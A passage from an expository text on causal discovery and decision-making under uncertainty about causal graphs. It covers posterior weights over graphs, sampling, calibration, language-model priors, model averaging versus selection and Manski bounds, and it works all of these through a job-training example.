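P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) × P(θ | G) dθ.

This is the probability of the data averaged over all values of θ, weighted by their prior plausibility. Unlike the best fit, this average does not automatically improve when a graph gains an arrow, because the extra arrow spreads the prior over many values that fit badly.

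The agency's table shows what this can and cannot settle. Take 200 records in the proportions of the table, and a prior that treats all possible values of the four cell probabilities as equally likely. The marginal likelihood of graph A is then about 1.4 million times that of the graph with no arrow, so 200 records virtually rule out the idea that training and work are unrelated. The marginal likelihood of graph B is exactly the same as that of graph A. The ratio of their posteriors is

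If two candidate graphs A and B give the data D the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities: P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = 1 × P(A) / P(B).

If the agency started out thinking A was one and a half times as likely as B, it will still think so after 200 or 20,000 records.

This is the right answer, since A and B describe the same set of possible tables, but it depends on choosing compatible priors for θ under the two graphs. One way is to start from a single prior over the four cells of the table and derive the priors for both graphs from it. Ni warns that separately giving each probability in both graphs the same prior need not make the priors compatible. Suppose 10% of people train and 50% find work, and an analyst gives each probability in each graph its own uniform prior. The marginal likelihood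 of A is then about 2.7 times that of B with 200 records and 2.8 times with 20,000. If the two graphs started out equally probable, A would end up with a posterior probability of about 0.73, only because of how the analyst wrote down the two models.

Real scoring methods can make far larger errors of this kind. Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, tested their own score on 174 equivalence classes of four-variable graphs. All graphs in a class should have scored the same, but in every class one scored higher than the rest. The median gap between the highest and lowest scores in a class was 8.4 in the natural logarithm, a factor of about 4,400. They warn users not to treat the resulting arrow directions as identified causal directions, and suggest a different score for anyone who needs equivalent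 graphs to score the same.

### Choosing a prior over graphs

The prior alone determines the weights within a class, so even a prior that looks neutral can matter a great deal. In the earlier class of X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y, Z is a measured skill, and training affects work only under X → Z → Y. If all graphs are equally likely, that graph gets a third of the class's weight.

An agent could just as well treat all orderings of the three variables as equally likely and then take the graph that fits each ordering. X ← Z → Y fits two orderings and each of the others fits one, so X → Z → Y now gets only a quarter. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) takes the links as known and uses a prior of this type, with the added restriction that X comes before Y. Here, that restriction would rule out X ← Z ← Y and give X → Z → Y a probability of one half. The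 probability that training works therefore varies between a quarter and a half depending on the prior, without any new data.

The prior also affects how many arrows the agent expects. Nikzad and colleagues explain that a uniform prior over graphs puts almost all its weight on graphs with many arrows, because most graphs have many. They also use a prior that divides a graph's weight by the number of variables once for each arrow it contains. Nazari and colleagues set the prior by the number of links regardless of direction, and point out that this gives more total weight to classes with more members. If an agent wants each class to count equally, it has to divide the weight among the classes first, then among the members of each class.

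### Assumptions that let data settle direction

Data can settle the direction of an arrow if the agent assumes that the mechanisms have a restricted form. Suppose the agency had recorded hours of training and later wages instead of two yes-or-no variables. Wages rise steeply over the first few hours and then level off, and the scatter of wages around the curve is the same at every number of hours. This pattern fits an additive-noise model, in which the effect equals a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause.

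When hours are predicted from wages instead, a given wage corresponds to a narrow range of hours on the steep part of the curve and a wide range on the flat part. The errors therefore depend on the wage, so this reverse prediction does not fit an additive-noise model. An analyst can fit both directions and check in which one the errors are independent of the supposed cause. If the relationship is a straight line and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), both directions pass the check and the method cannot identify the direction. It can identify the direction of a straight-line relationship when the noise is non-Gaussian.

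The check can fail in several ways. If the scatter of wages grows with hours, both directions may fail. An analyst who fits too simple a curve may find dependent errors in the correct direction. Measurement error and unmeasured common causes can also make the comparison unreliable. Kaptein's implementation returns whichever direction has the less dependent errors, even when both fit badly.

If an analyst knows that all noise terms have the same variance, the variances of the variables can also reveal the causal direction. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y equals X plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then Y has variance 2, and the variable with the smaller variance must be the cause. But this inference depends on the units. If someone records Y in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.5, and the reverse graph satisfies the equal-variance assumption exactly, because the noise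 in predicting X from Y also has variance 0.5. More data would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong direction. Ni concludes that analysts should not treat rescaling variables as harmless when they use these methods, and cites work showing that patterns in the variances make some methods look better in simulations than they should.

Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, explain that when such assumptions are true, and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true graph as the sample grows, provided the prior gave that graph a nonzero probability. Because this depends on the assumptions being true, an agent that is only 70% confident in additive noise shouldn't adopt the posterior that follows from it. The agent can calculate the graphs' probabilities with and without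 the assumption, then average the two sets, starting from weights of 70% and 30% and adjusting them for how well each version fits the data. These two methods don't help with the agency's yes-or-no variables, so the agency would need an experiment or outside knowledge.

### Sampling when there are too many graphs

With dozens of variables, an agent can't calculate P(D | G) × P(G) for every graph, but it can sample graphs roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from any graph and repeatedly proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow. It rejects changes that create a cycle. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it accepts any other change that raises P(D | G) × P(G), and accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. P(D) cancels out of this ratio, so the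 agent doesn't need to calculate a sum over all the graphs.

If the agency gives A a prior of 0.6 and B a prior of 0.4, and we consider only the reversals between them, the program always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In the long run it spends 60% of its time at A, because with that split it moves equally often in each direction (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 × 1).

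Sampling is slower on larger problems. Nikzad and colleagues found that only about 0.5% of proposed changes were accepted on data from a benchmark network of 37 variables, and 0.017% on data from one of 441 variables. Their faster program skips most of the rejected proposals, which makes runs of trillions of steps practical even on the largest network, where earlier studies reported runs of a few million. A long run can still miss whole regions of graphs, because moving from one good graph to another may require several changes that each make the graph worse. A common check is to run the program several times from scratch. *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (2026) uses ten runs and reports the largest difference between any two in the estimated probability of an arrow. A large difference means the runs have not converged, but a small one is weaker evidence that they have,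 since all ten may have missed the same graphs.

Faster approximations can fail in ways that are particularly bad for decisions. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) tested several methods with a score and a prior that give equivalent graphs equal posteriors. One of the methods, DiBS, found many equivalence classes but too few of the graphs within each. For the agency, a sampler with that fault might return only A and never B. An analyst who checked only how well the sampled graphs fitted the data would not notice the fault, because A fits as well as B.

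The sampled graphs are also worth keeping whole, because a separate probability for each arrow doesn't show which arrows occur together. In the three-graph class with the skill Z, equal weights give the arrow X → Z a probability of 1/3 and Z → Y a probability of 2/3. The probability that training affects work through the skill is 1/3, because X → Z never occurs without Z → Y. Multiplying the two arrow probabilities would wrongly give 2/9. Ni adds that if an analyst keeps only the arrows with probabilities above some cut-off, the resulting graph can contain a cycle even though no sampled graph does.

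### Bootstrap frequencies

Many analysts use the bootstrap instead. They sample with replacement from the original records to make a new data set of the same size, run a discovery algorithm on it, and repeat this many times. If X → Y appears in 80 of 100 results, they may report 80% confidence in that edge.

That number measures how consistently the algorithm gives the same output. *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024), which reports such percentages, cautions that they estimate the probability that the algorithm would produce the arrow, not the probability that the arrow is real. In the agency's case, the two can differ widely. If an algorithm scores A and B equally and breaks ties alphabetically, it will return A for every resampled data set. A's bootstrap frequency will be 100%, while the posterior stays equal to the prior. *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing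 Calibration* (2017) notes more generally that bootstrap frequencies may not match the true probabilities even with unlimited resamples.

Bootstrap shares can still be useful. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner introduced bootstrapping for learning graphs, and *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2013) reports that features with high bootstrap confidence were seldom false. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) reviews later studies. Those studies found good results for one algorithm that allows hidden causes, but they also found that a common score favours graphs with too many arrows when applied to resampled data. Kaptein uses each graph's share of 100 bootstrap samples as P(G | D) in simulations where the data do contain information about direction, so the share is easier to defend there than it would be for the agency's table.

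### Checking the probabilities against known graphs

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true. For example, about 80% of the arrows given a probability of 0.8 should be real. Researchers usually check this by simulating data from known graphs. Some also report the Brier score, which *SVI-DAG* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between an arrow's probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the arrow is there and 0 if it isn't. An arrow given a probability of 0.5 always contributes 0.25 to this average, while one given a probability of 0 or 1 contributes 0 if the probability is right and 1 if it is wrong.

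Recent studies have found that the probabilities given to arrows can be too high or too low. In Nazari and colleagues' results, arrows with probabilities above 0.8 had an average probability of 0.99, but only 93.6% were real. Their middling probabilities were also too high. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) found the opposite on simulated graphs of 500 variables with data from interventions, where arrows were real more often than their probabilities implied. An agent therefore can't correct graph posteriors by always adjusting them in the same direction.

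Such checks are weak evidence about the probabilities an agent would get from its own data, because in a simulation the researcher usually knows that there are no hidden causes and that the noise has the assumed form. Within an equivalence class, calibration depends entirely on the prior. If the agency gave even odds that training causes employment in each of a hundred programmes with tables like its own, it would be calibrated only if training caused employment in about half of them.

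An agent can use known causal relationships to correct its probabilities for unknown ones. *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* describes a method that compares an algorithm's probabilities with the truth for a small unbiased sample of variable pairs, then uses the comparison to adjust the probabilities for the other pairs. The agency has only one pair of variables, but it could look at past trials of similar programmes. If training had raised employment in 12 of 20 comparable trials, the agency could reasonably start by giving graphs with such an effect a total probability of about 0.6. However, published trials may not be a fair sample, and the agency's programme may differ from the ones tested.

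### Asking experts and language models

An expert's opinion can also change the weights. If an expert gets directions right 80% of the time whichever way the arrow runs, their answer of "A" multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8 in A. But a second expert who learned from the same textbook adds much less than another factor of 4. The agency also may not know how often either expert is right.

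Several research groups now ask language models which variables cause which. *CausalGuard* (2026) asks a model whether one variable directly causes another. It divides the model's probability of answering yes by its total probability of answering yes or no, and uses the result as the prior probability of the corresponding arrow. It uses these priors only to propose candidate graphs, not as final weights.

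Mohsin and colleagues tested how much a language model's answers add to the results of causal discovery algorithms. They simulated data from five benchmark networks with known graphs and 8 to 37 variables, then ran two discovery algorithms on samples of 500 and 2,000 observations. For each line that an algorithm left without a direction, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 which of the two variables caused the other. They asked each question ten times, varying the order of the variables' names, and adopted a direction if at least six answers agreed on it and the resulting arrows could still form an acyclic graph.

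The measure of success was directed F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct arrows, FP the false ones and FN the true arrows that are missing. A perfect graph scores 1. Averaged over the five networks, directions from the language model scored 0.083 higher than directions chosen by coin flip, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.146. Coin flips scored 0.104 higher than leaving the lines undirected, presumably because random arrows are often right and undirected lines earn no credit. The language model's total gain over undirected lines was 0.186, all of which would have looked like causal knowledge without the coin-flip comparison.

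The model seemed to use the meaning of the variables. It gave the correct direction in 89% of answers with the original names and descriptions, 82% with anonymised variables, and 55% with shuffled descriptions. Mohsin and colleagues don't rule out that the model had seen these well-known benchmarks in training. They call their intervals exploratory because five networks are not a random sample of causal problems. Their surviving records also don't show that the coin-flip arrows went through exactly the same checks as the model's.

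Choosing which arrows to ask about was harder. The researchers tried asking about arrows whose direction often changed between bootstrap samples, but this had no clear advantage over choosing arrows at random. They also tried to guarantee that no more than 20% of adopted directions would be wrong on average. Their main method needed at least 52 independent networks with known graphs to guarantee this, even if the model made no mistakes on any of them. They had at most ten, and a tighter bound would still have needed 19.

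### When the true graph is not on the list

The posterior probabilities sum to one over the graphs on the list, even if the true graph is missing. Dhir and colleagues note that most methods for learning causal models from data assume there are no hidden common causes. That assumption would exclude the agency's graph C before the calculation began, and all the probability would go to A, B and the graph with no arrow. The agency can add C to the list. But C, like A and B, can reproduce any table of two variables, so with compatible priors the records won't change its probability relative to theirs.

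Mohsin and colleagues measured how often a list of candidate graphs contains the true graph. They started with a list of graphs and the edge directions a language model proposed, then kept every graph that disagreed with at most k of the proposals. They chose k using other cases where they knew the true graph, so that they would rarely discard the true graph.

This worked when the list started as the true graph's exact equivalence class, which guaranteed that the true graph was on it. Across three networks, allowing no disagreements kept the true graph only a third of the time. Allowing four disagreements kept it every time and reduced the average list from 122 graphs to 44. All of that reduction came from the network with 336 graphs in its class.

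In practice, an agent has to learn the list from data. Of 80 planned tasks in which an algorithm did this, the list contained the true graph in three. Mohsin and colleagues then tried broader lists:

| How they built the list | Tasks with the true graph on the list | Mean number of graphs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graphs in the estimated equivalence class | 3 of 80 (3.75%) | 44.6 | 12 |
| The same links, with directions relaxed | 4 of 80 (5%) | 280.4 | 61 |
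| All graphs found across bootstrap samples | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 4,291.4 | 116 |

Making the list almost a hundred times longer on average recovered the true graph in only three more tasks. Relaxing the directions helped in only one task, which suggests that the estimated links were usually wrong too. No way of choosing k can fix this, because choosing k only removes graphs from the list and cannot add a missing one.

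However, an agent may not need the exact graph. A wrong graph can imply the right effect if its mistakes don't matter for the action. For the narrowest lists, the ranges of effects that Mohsin and colleagues calculated from the graphs contained the true effect about 60% of the time, although the true graph was almost never on the list. That is still poor for ranges built from nominal 95% intervals.

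Mohsin and colleagues prove that a graph with only one or two wrong arrows can still give an effect that is far from correct. Let X be Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let Y = bX plus independent noise of the same kind, so that raising X by one unit raises Y by b. As with A and B, the reverse graph Y → X can generate exactly the same data, and under it X has no effect on Y. Now add h other pairs of variables, each linked by an arrow but unconnected to X, Y and the other pairs. An agent can make h mistakes by reversing the arrows in all the added pairs and still get the effect of X on Y exactly right. If it instead reverses X → Y and h − 1 of the added arrows, it makes the same number of mistakes but concludes that the effect is 0 instead of b.

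Because b can be arbitrarily large, the number of wrong arrows doesn't limit the error unless the agent has some other reason to limit the strength of effects or to trust particular paths. The agency's outcomes are limited because employment rates must lie between 0% and 100%. Even so, confusing A with B gets only one arrow wrong but changes the predicted effect of training by 40 percentage points.

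## Averaging over the graphs, and when it changes the choice

Once the agency has probabilities for its graphs, it can use them in two ways. Under model selection, it picks the most probable graph and acts as if that graph were certain. Under model averaging, it computes each action's expected utility under every candidate graph, then averages the results, weighting each by the graph's probability. The two methods often lead to the same action, and averaging is worth the extra work only when they lead to different ones.

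### The calculation

Model averaging is Stern's formula with the posterior over graphs as the agent's credences. If V(do(a), G) is the expected utility of action a when graph G is true, the agent takes the action with the largest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(G | D) × V(do(a), G), with the sum running over the candidate graphs.

If the agent is also unsure how strong an effect is within a graph, V is itself an average over the possible strengths.

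Suppose the agency sets graph C aside and gives graph A probability p and graph B probability 1 − p. Training everyone is worth 55p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 20p, and training no one is worth 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p. The two are equal at p = 0.375.

| Probability of A | Train everyone | Train no one | Choice by averaging | Choice by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41 | 44 | Train no one | Train no one |
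| 0.4 | 43 | 42 | Train everyone | Train no one |
| 0.45 | 44 | 41 | Train everyone | Train no one |
| 0.6 | 47 | 38 | Train everyone | Train everyone |

Under model selection, the choice changes at p = 0.5, so the methods disagree only when p is between 0.375 and 0.5. At p = 0.4, B is the more probable graph, but the agency would lose more by wrongly rejecting A. It loses 25 per person if it trains no one and A is true (55 − 30), but 15 if it trains everyone and B is true (50 − 35). The expected loss is therefore 10 per person for training no one and 9 for training everyone, so averaging favors training everyone.

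The methods can also disagree when the agent is fairly confident. If training cost 36 per trainee instead of 15, the agency should train everyone only if p were above 0.9. At p = 0.8, an agency using model selection would still train everyone, even though that would be worth 30 per person and training no one would be worth 34.

At the original cost, leaving people to choose is worth 42.5 whatever p is. The other two options are also worth 42.5 at p = 0.375, and at every other p the better of them is worth more. An agency that averages therefore never has a reason to prefer the safe option, because certainty itself adds nothing to expected utility.

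The agency can get the same answer by averaging its predictions first. At p = 0.4, the chance of finding work is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58% if everyone trains and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42% if no one does. With each job worth 100 and training costing 15 per person, the expected utilities are again 43 and 42. This shortcut works whenever utility depends only on the action and its outcome. It would not work if the costs also depended on the graph, which Kaptein's loss function allows.

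### Averaging utilities, not recommendations

Kaptein describes averaging in two ways that are not equivalent. The formal rule averages losses (negative utilities) and then chooses an action, as above. But in the job-training example, Kaptein finds the best policy under each graph and then weights those policies, giving 0.6 to the policy from the graph where training works and 0.4 to the other.

An agency would naturally carry out a policy that is 60% "train everyone" and 40% "train no one" by training a random 60% of people. At p = 0.6, that is worth 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 38 = 43.4 per person. Training everyone is worth 47, and an agency that ignored B would have done that. Averaging the recommendations can therefore be worse than model selection.

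The two kinds of averaging do coincide when the agency only has to forecast the effect of training and its loss is the square of its error. The best forecast is 40 points under A and zero under B. At p = 0.6, a forecast of f has an expected loss of 0.6(40 − f)² + 0.4f², which is smallest at f = 24, the weighted average of the two forecasts. In *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation*, Horii (2021) proves more generally that, for linear models under squared-error loss, the best estimate of an intervention's mean effect is the average of the estimates from each graph, weighted by the graphs' posterior probabilities.

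The match depends on the loss having the same shape under every graph. If squared errors count three times as much when A is true, the best forecast rises from 24 to about 33. If the loss is the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best forecast is 40, because A has more than half the probability.

Kaptein gives an example in which averaging can go wrong. The loss is zero if the absolute value of the effect multiplied by the action exceeds a threshold, and a large number M otherwise. If the effects under two equally probable graphs have opposite signs, Kaptein writes, averaging may give an action near zero and incur M under both, whereas selecting one graph may avoid the loss.

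This problem arises only from averaging the actions. Suppose the effects are 1 and −1, the threshold is 0.5, and the actions 1 and −1 are averaged to 0. An action of 0 has a loss of M under both graphs, so an agent that averaged losses would rank it last. An action of 1 has no loss under either graph, because the formula ignores the sign. Even if the sign mattered, an action of 1 would have an expected loss of M/2, which is still less than M. If the probabilities are right, selection can never have a lower expected loss than averaging the losses, because the latter minimizes expected loss.

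### Variance within graphs and between them

The agency may also want to report how uncertain the effect is. At p = 0.4 with 200 records, disagreement between the graphs accounts for about 96% of the variance, much as it did when A and B were equally probable. Ni points out that an analyst who selects a single graph and reports only its results leaves out this part of the variance. Model selection picks B here, so the analyst would report an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty, despite thinking there was a 40% chance of a large effect.

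A mean and a standard deviation are also a poor summary. The averaged effect is 16 points, which neither graph predicts. The usual 95% range around it would run from about −23 to 55 points, although harm is very unlikely under either graph. It is clearer to report a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of an effect of roughly 27 to 53 points. Ni notes that confidence sets allowing for an uncertain direction can have a similar form, with an isolated zero and a separate range of other values.

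The agency's choice depends only on the average effect, not on this variance, because each extra job is worth the same 100. The average is 16 points, just above the 15 needed to justify training everyone. If the agency minded one large failure more than several small ones, it would need a different utility function, and the variance would matter too.

### When averaging pays

Kaptein gives three conditions under which averaging should improve decisions: the agent is substantially unsure of the graph, the graphs recommend clearly different actions, and the loss depends strongly on the action. Kaptein states a proposition for each condition but prints no proofs of these three propositions, and two of them are false as stated.

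The proposition about uncertainty is the safest, because as one graph's probability approaches 1, averaging and selection converge on the same action, as long as the losses under the other graph are limited.

Another proposition is that if the best actions under the two graphs differ by at most ε, the actions chosen by averaging and selection also differ by at most ε. This is true if, under each graph, the loss only grows as the action moves away from the best one, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose setting 1 on a machine has no loss under one graph and a loss of 10 under the other, setting 2 is the reverse, and setting 10 has a loss of 1 under both. The best settings under the two graphs are only one step apart. But if the graphs are equally likely, settings 1 and 2 each have an expected loss of 5, so averaging picks setting 10 while selection picks 1 or 2.

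The remaining proposition gives a minimum for the benefit of averaging. This minimum is the product of the sensitivity of the loss, the distance between the two best actions, the probability of the less likely graph and the probability that selection picks the wrong graph. In the training example at p = 0.4, switching between training everyone and no one changes the value by at least 15, so the sensitivity is 15. If the two actions are counted as one unit apart, the bound is 15 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.4 per person. The actual benefit is 1, which is below the bound. At p = 0.6 the bound is again 2.4, but averaging and selection lead to the same action, so the benefit is zero.

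The bound is also uninformative for quadratic losses, which Kaptein uses in simulations. Two actions equally far above and below the best one have the same loss, so the sensitivity, as Kaptein defines it, is zero. A direct calculation is more useful. Suppose the effect has slope E under one graph and zero under the other, and that an action a has a loss of ½(slope − a)² + λa², where λ is the cost of acting. If m is the probability of the less likely graph, averaging reduces the expected loss by

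½ × m² × E² / (1 + 2λ).

This broadly supports Kaptein's conditions. The benefit grows with uncertainty about the graph and with the gap between the effects, and shrinks when acting is expensive.

Kaptein proves that averaging is optimal, but this is close to true by definition, because averaging picks the action with the lowest average loss and "optimal" means having the lowest average loss. The proof assumes that the true graph is one of the two and that the agent's priors match how often each graph occurs. Kaptein also claims "frequentist" optimality in a further theorem. A frequentist guarantee normally holds for each possible truth separately, but Kaptein's holds only on average over true graphs and parameters drawn from the same prior, so it gives no protection in a particular case. If B is true and the agency has p = 0.4, averaging leads it to train everyone for a value of 35, while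 selection would have given it 50. Averaging does better, with a mean value of 43 against 42, only across many programmes of which 40% fit graph A.

### A simulation of averaging and selection

To test the idea, Kaptein simulated pairs of continuous variables in which X caused Y or Y caused X with equal probability. In some data sets the relationship was curved, and in others it was straight but the noise grew with the cause. Samples ranged from 10 to 500 observations. An additive-noise method and a regression method each estimated the probability of X → Y from 100 bootstrap samples. The agent then chose how strongly to act at each data point, aiming to match the slope of X's effect on Y.

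Over 6,400 runs, the mean loss was 0.103 lower with averaging than with selection.

| Runs | Additive-noise method | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Low cost of acting (λ = 0.1) | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of acting (λ = 0.9) | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Large effects | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effects | 0.137 | 0.023 |

The advantage also shrank in larger samples, by about 0.0001 for each additional observation, or roughly 0.05 between the smallest and largest samples. Kaptein attributes this to the estimated probabilities moving towards 0 or 1. Individual runs varied widely. For the additive-noise method, the standard deviation of the difference was 0.325, more than twice its mean.

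With the additive-noise method, effect size made surprisingly little difference. One likely reason is that "small" described the true slope from cause to effect, while an agent that mistakes the direction uses the slope for predicting the cause from the effect. In the curved data sets where Y causes X, the best straight line for predicting Y from X has a slope of about 0.9 in the small setting and 0.4 in the large one, if the stated noise figure is a variance. An agent that wrongly chose X → Y would therefore act more strongly in the small setting.

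The simulations averaged actions, which is harmless with an ordinary quadratic loss. But the loss as printed penalises the size of an action twice. It measures the distance from a target that Kaptein has already reduced to allow for the penalty on acting, then adds the penalty again. This favours whichever method takes the smaller action. That is averaging when selection picks X → Y, and selection when it picks Y → X and so does nothing. The published averages don't show how much of the 0.103 comes from this.

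The test conditions were also favorable. Kaptein chose curved relationships and uneven noise because discovery methods can use them to find the direction. There were no hidden common causes, and the analysis used a straight line or a flexible curve to match whichever had generated the data. The results are evidence that averaging helps when the weights are informative, but little can be concluded from them about the agency's two yes-or-no variables, because the data there contain no information about direction.

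### Averaging with many variables

When there are too many graphs to list, the agent can sample them and average over the sample. *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (2020) cites earlier work on linear Gaussian models in which this approach estimated causal effects more accurately than IDA, a method that estimates one equivalence class and calculates an effect for each graph in it. The main obstacle to sampling and averaging is the amount of computation required.

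In a linear model, the effect within each graph is easy to calculate. The analyst multiplies the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y, then adds the products. If each unit of X directly raises Y by 0.3 and Z by 0.5, and each unit of Z raises Y by 0.4, the total effect of X on Y is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If a graph has no directed path from X to Y, the effect is exactly zero.

*Bayesian inference of causal effects from observational data in Gaussian graphical models* (Castelletti and Consonni, 2021) uses this to estimate the graph and the effect together. It derives the priors for every graph's coefficients from a single prior on the graph with all possible links. *BCDAG* (Castelletti and Mascaro, 2026) describes software based on a related method. The program samples graphs by Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, it draws coefficients and noise variances from their posterior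 under the current graph and calculates the effect they imply. The mean of thousands of these effects is the model-averaged estimate. The program also reports how often the effect was negative, zero or positive, which avoids the misleading summary described earlier.

Castelletti and Consonni (2020), in *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models*, extend the approach to a yes-or-no outcome by modeling it as whether a hidden continuous variable crosses a threshold. The other variables must still be continuous. The agency could use this method if it had recorded hours of training, but it can't with the records it has.

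Horii avoids summing over graphs when the agent knows which way every possible arrow would point and is unsure only whether each one exists. Five possible arrows give 2⁵ = 32 graphs, and 30 give over a billion. A missing arrow is the same as an arrow with a coefficient of zero, so the agent can keep one graph with all the arrows and use a prior that gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. Horii replaces this prior with a smooth one that favours values near zero, which makes the calculation faster but approximate. The method can't represent uncertainty about an arrow's direction, so it couldn't compare A with B.

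Dhir and colleagues skip the separate steps by training a neural network, MACE-TNP, on simulated data sets. For each data set, a program draws a graph and mechanisms from a prior, generates ordinary observations, then intervenes on one variable and records what happens to another. The network takes the observations and the intervention as input and predicts the distribution of outcomes. Because many graphs could have produced similar observations, the best prediction is the average of the outcome distributions under those graphs, weighted by the graphs' posterior probabilities. With unlimited training tasks and a large enough network, perfect training would yield exactly this average.

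They scored predictions by how little probability the methods gave to the true outcomes of interventions, so lower scores are better. They compared MACE-TNP with other methods that average over graphs and with one that commits to a single graph:

| Test data | MACE-TNP | Best other averaging method | Single graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, random smooth mechanisms | 563.9 | 628.5 | 749.4 |
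| 3 variables, neural-network mechanisms | 527.9 | 588.0 | 815.6 |
| 20 variables | 660.4 | 686.3 | 942.7 |
| 40 variables | 665.8 | 683.0 | 986.0 |

Averaging alone did not guarantee a good result. On the three-variable data with neural-network mechanisms, one of the other averaging methods scored 851.2, worse than the single-graph method. MACE-TNP also did worse on types of mechanism that were not in its training data. A version trained on neural-network mechanisms scored 678.0 on smooth mechanisms, worse than every other averaging method in that test. Training on both types lowered the score to 583.9.

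The only real data came from experiments on 11 proteins. MACE-TNP scored 998.9 and the strongest competing method scored 1000.9, a difference far smaller than the reported error of more than 100 on each score.

Dhir and colleagues also confirmed that the network can't recover information that isn't in the data. They tested it on two variables whose causal direction could not be determined from observations. As the sample grew, its predictions approached the correct average over both directions but stayed some distance from the true effect of an intervention. The same happened with three variables when a common cause was hidden from the network.

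### When the weights are wrong

Averaging depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose training works in 30% of programmes like the agency's, but the agency's method gives graph A a probability of 0.45. Averaging then leads the agency to train everyone, which is actually worth 41 per person. Model selection would lead it to train no one, which is worth 44. Kaptein accepts that selection can do better in this way when the probabilities are badly calibrated.

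The agency makes the wrong choice only if its probability and the correct one lie on opposite sides of 0.375. The loss per person is then 40 times the difference between the correct probability and 0.375, which is 1 if the correct probability is 0.35 and 11 if it is 0.1.

Overconfident weights also remove the benefit of averaging. If a sampler returns only graph A, averaging over its sample gives the same result as selecting A.

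The weights on the graphs can be far off even when the model's assumptions hold. In a demonstration, Castelletti and Mascaro simulated 200 observations of eight variables from a known graph in which variable 3 causes variable 2. Their program gave this arrow a probability of 0.08 and the reverse arrow 0.92. This is probably because variable 6 affects variable 2 both directly and through variable 3, and the two effects nearly cancel, so the data resemble those from a graph in which variable 6 has no effect on variable 2. An agent that wanted to change variable 2 by intervening on variable 3 would average over the graphs and estimate the effect at about a tenth of its true size or less.

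Within an equivalence class, the choice can depend on the prior alone. In the class of three graphs with a measured skill Z, training affected work only under X → Z → Y, and two reasonable priors gave that graph probabilities of a quarter and a half. If training raises employment by 40 points under that graph, the averaged effect is 10 points under the first prior and 20 under the second. The agency should train no one under the first prior and everyone under the second.

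Bringing back graph C adds a further problem, because C doesn't give a single effect to average. Suppose the agency gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.5 and C 0.2. Graph A contributes 12 points to the averaged effect and B contributes nothing. Under C, the effect could be anything from −30 to 70 points, so C contributes between −6 and 14. The averaged effect therefore lies between 6 and 26 points, so it could be above or below the 15 that would justify training everyone.

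## Bounding an effect that the data cannot fix

Under graph C, the effect of training could be anywhere from 30 points of harm to 70 points of benefit, so the agency had no single value to use in its average. This range follows from a short argument about outcomes the agency has never observed. Further assumptions can narrow it, sometimes enough to settle the choice.

### The range with no assumptions

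Suppose the agency trains everyone. Out of every 100 people, 50 would have trained anyway, and 35 of them find work. Nobody knows how the other 50 would fare after training. If none of them would find work, employment is 35%, and if all of them would, it is 85%. The same reasoning applies if the agency trains no one. Of the 50 people who don't train now, 15 find work, and the 50 who do train now might all fail or all succeed without the course, so employment is between 15% and 65%. In general,

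P(X=x, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) ≤ P(X=x, Y=1) + 1 − P(X=x).

The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. They hold under any causal graph, as long as people who already train would do equally well if the agency required them to train.

The effect of training is the difference between the two employment rates. It is at least 35 − 65 = −30 points and at most 85 − 15 = 70 points. This range is 100 points wide, as it would be for any table with a yes-or-no outcome, because the range for training everyone is as wide as the share of people who don't train now, and the range for training no one is as wide as the share who do. The two shares add up to 100%. Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so observational data halve the range, but they can't be used to determine whether the effect is positive.

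Sorting people into response types, as Bellot (2026) does in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, makes the reason easier to see. Some people would find work whether or not they trained, and some wouldn't find work either way. A third type would find work only if they trained, and a fourth only if they didn't. Each cell of the agency's table mixes two of these types. For example, each of the 35 people who trained and found work either needed the training or would have found work anyway.

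The effect is lowest if training harms as many people as the table allows and helps nobody. Those it could harm are the 15 who trained and found no work and the 15 who found work without training, so the lowest effect is 30 fewer people in work per 100. The effect is highest if training helps everyone else, meaning the 35 who trained and found work and the 35 who did neither, which gives 70 more people in work per 100. The range always includes zero, because a table like this can never rule out that training has no effect.

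These bounds are sharp, meaning that each end is the true effect in some causal model that fits the table. They require the outcome to have a known minimum and maximum. If the agency measured wages with no upper limit, the same argument would give an infinitely wide range. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) points out that several later bounding methods also need bounded outcomes.

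### Assumptions that narrow the range

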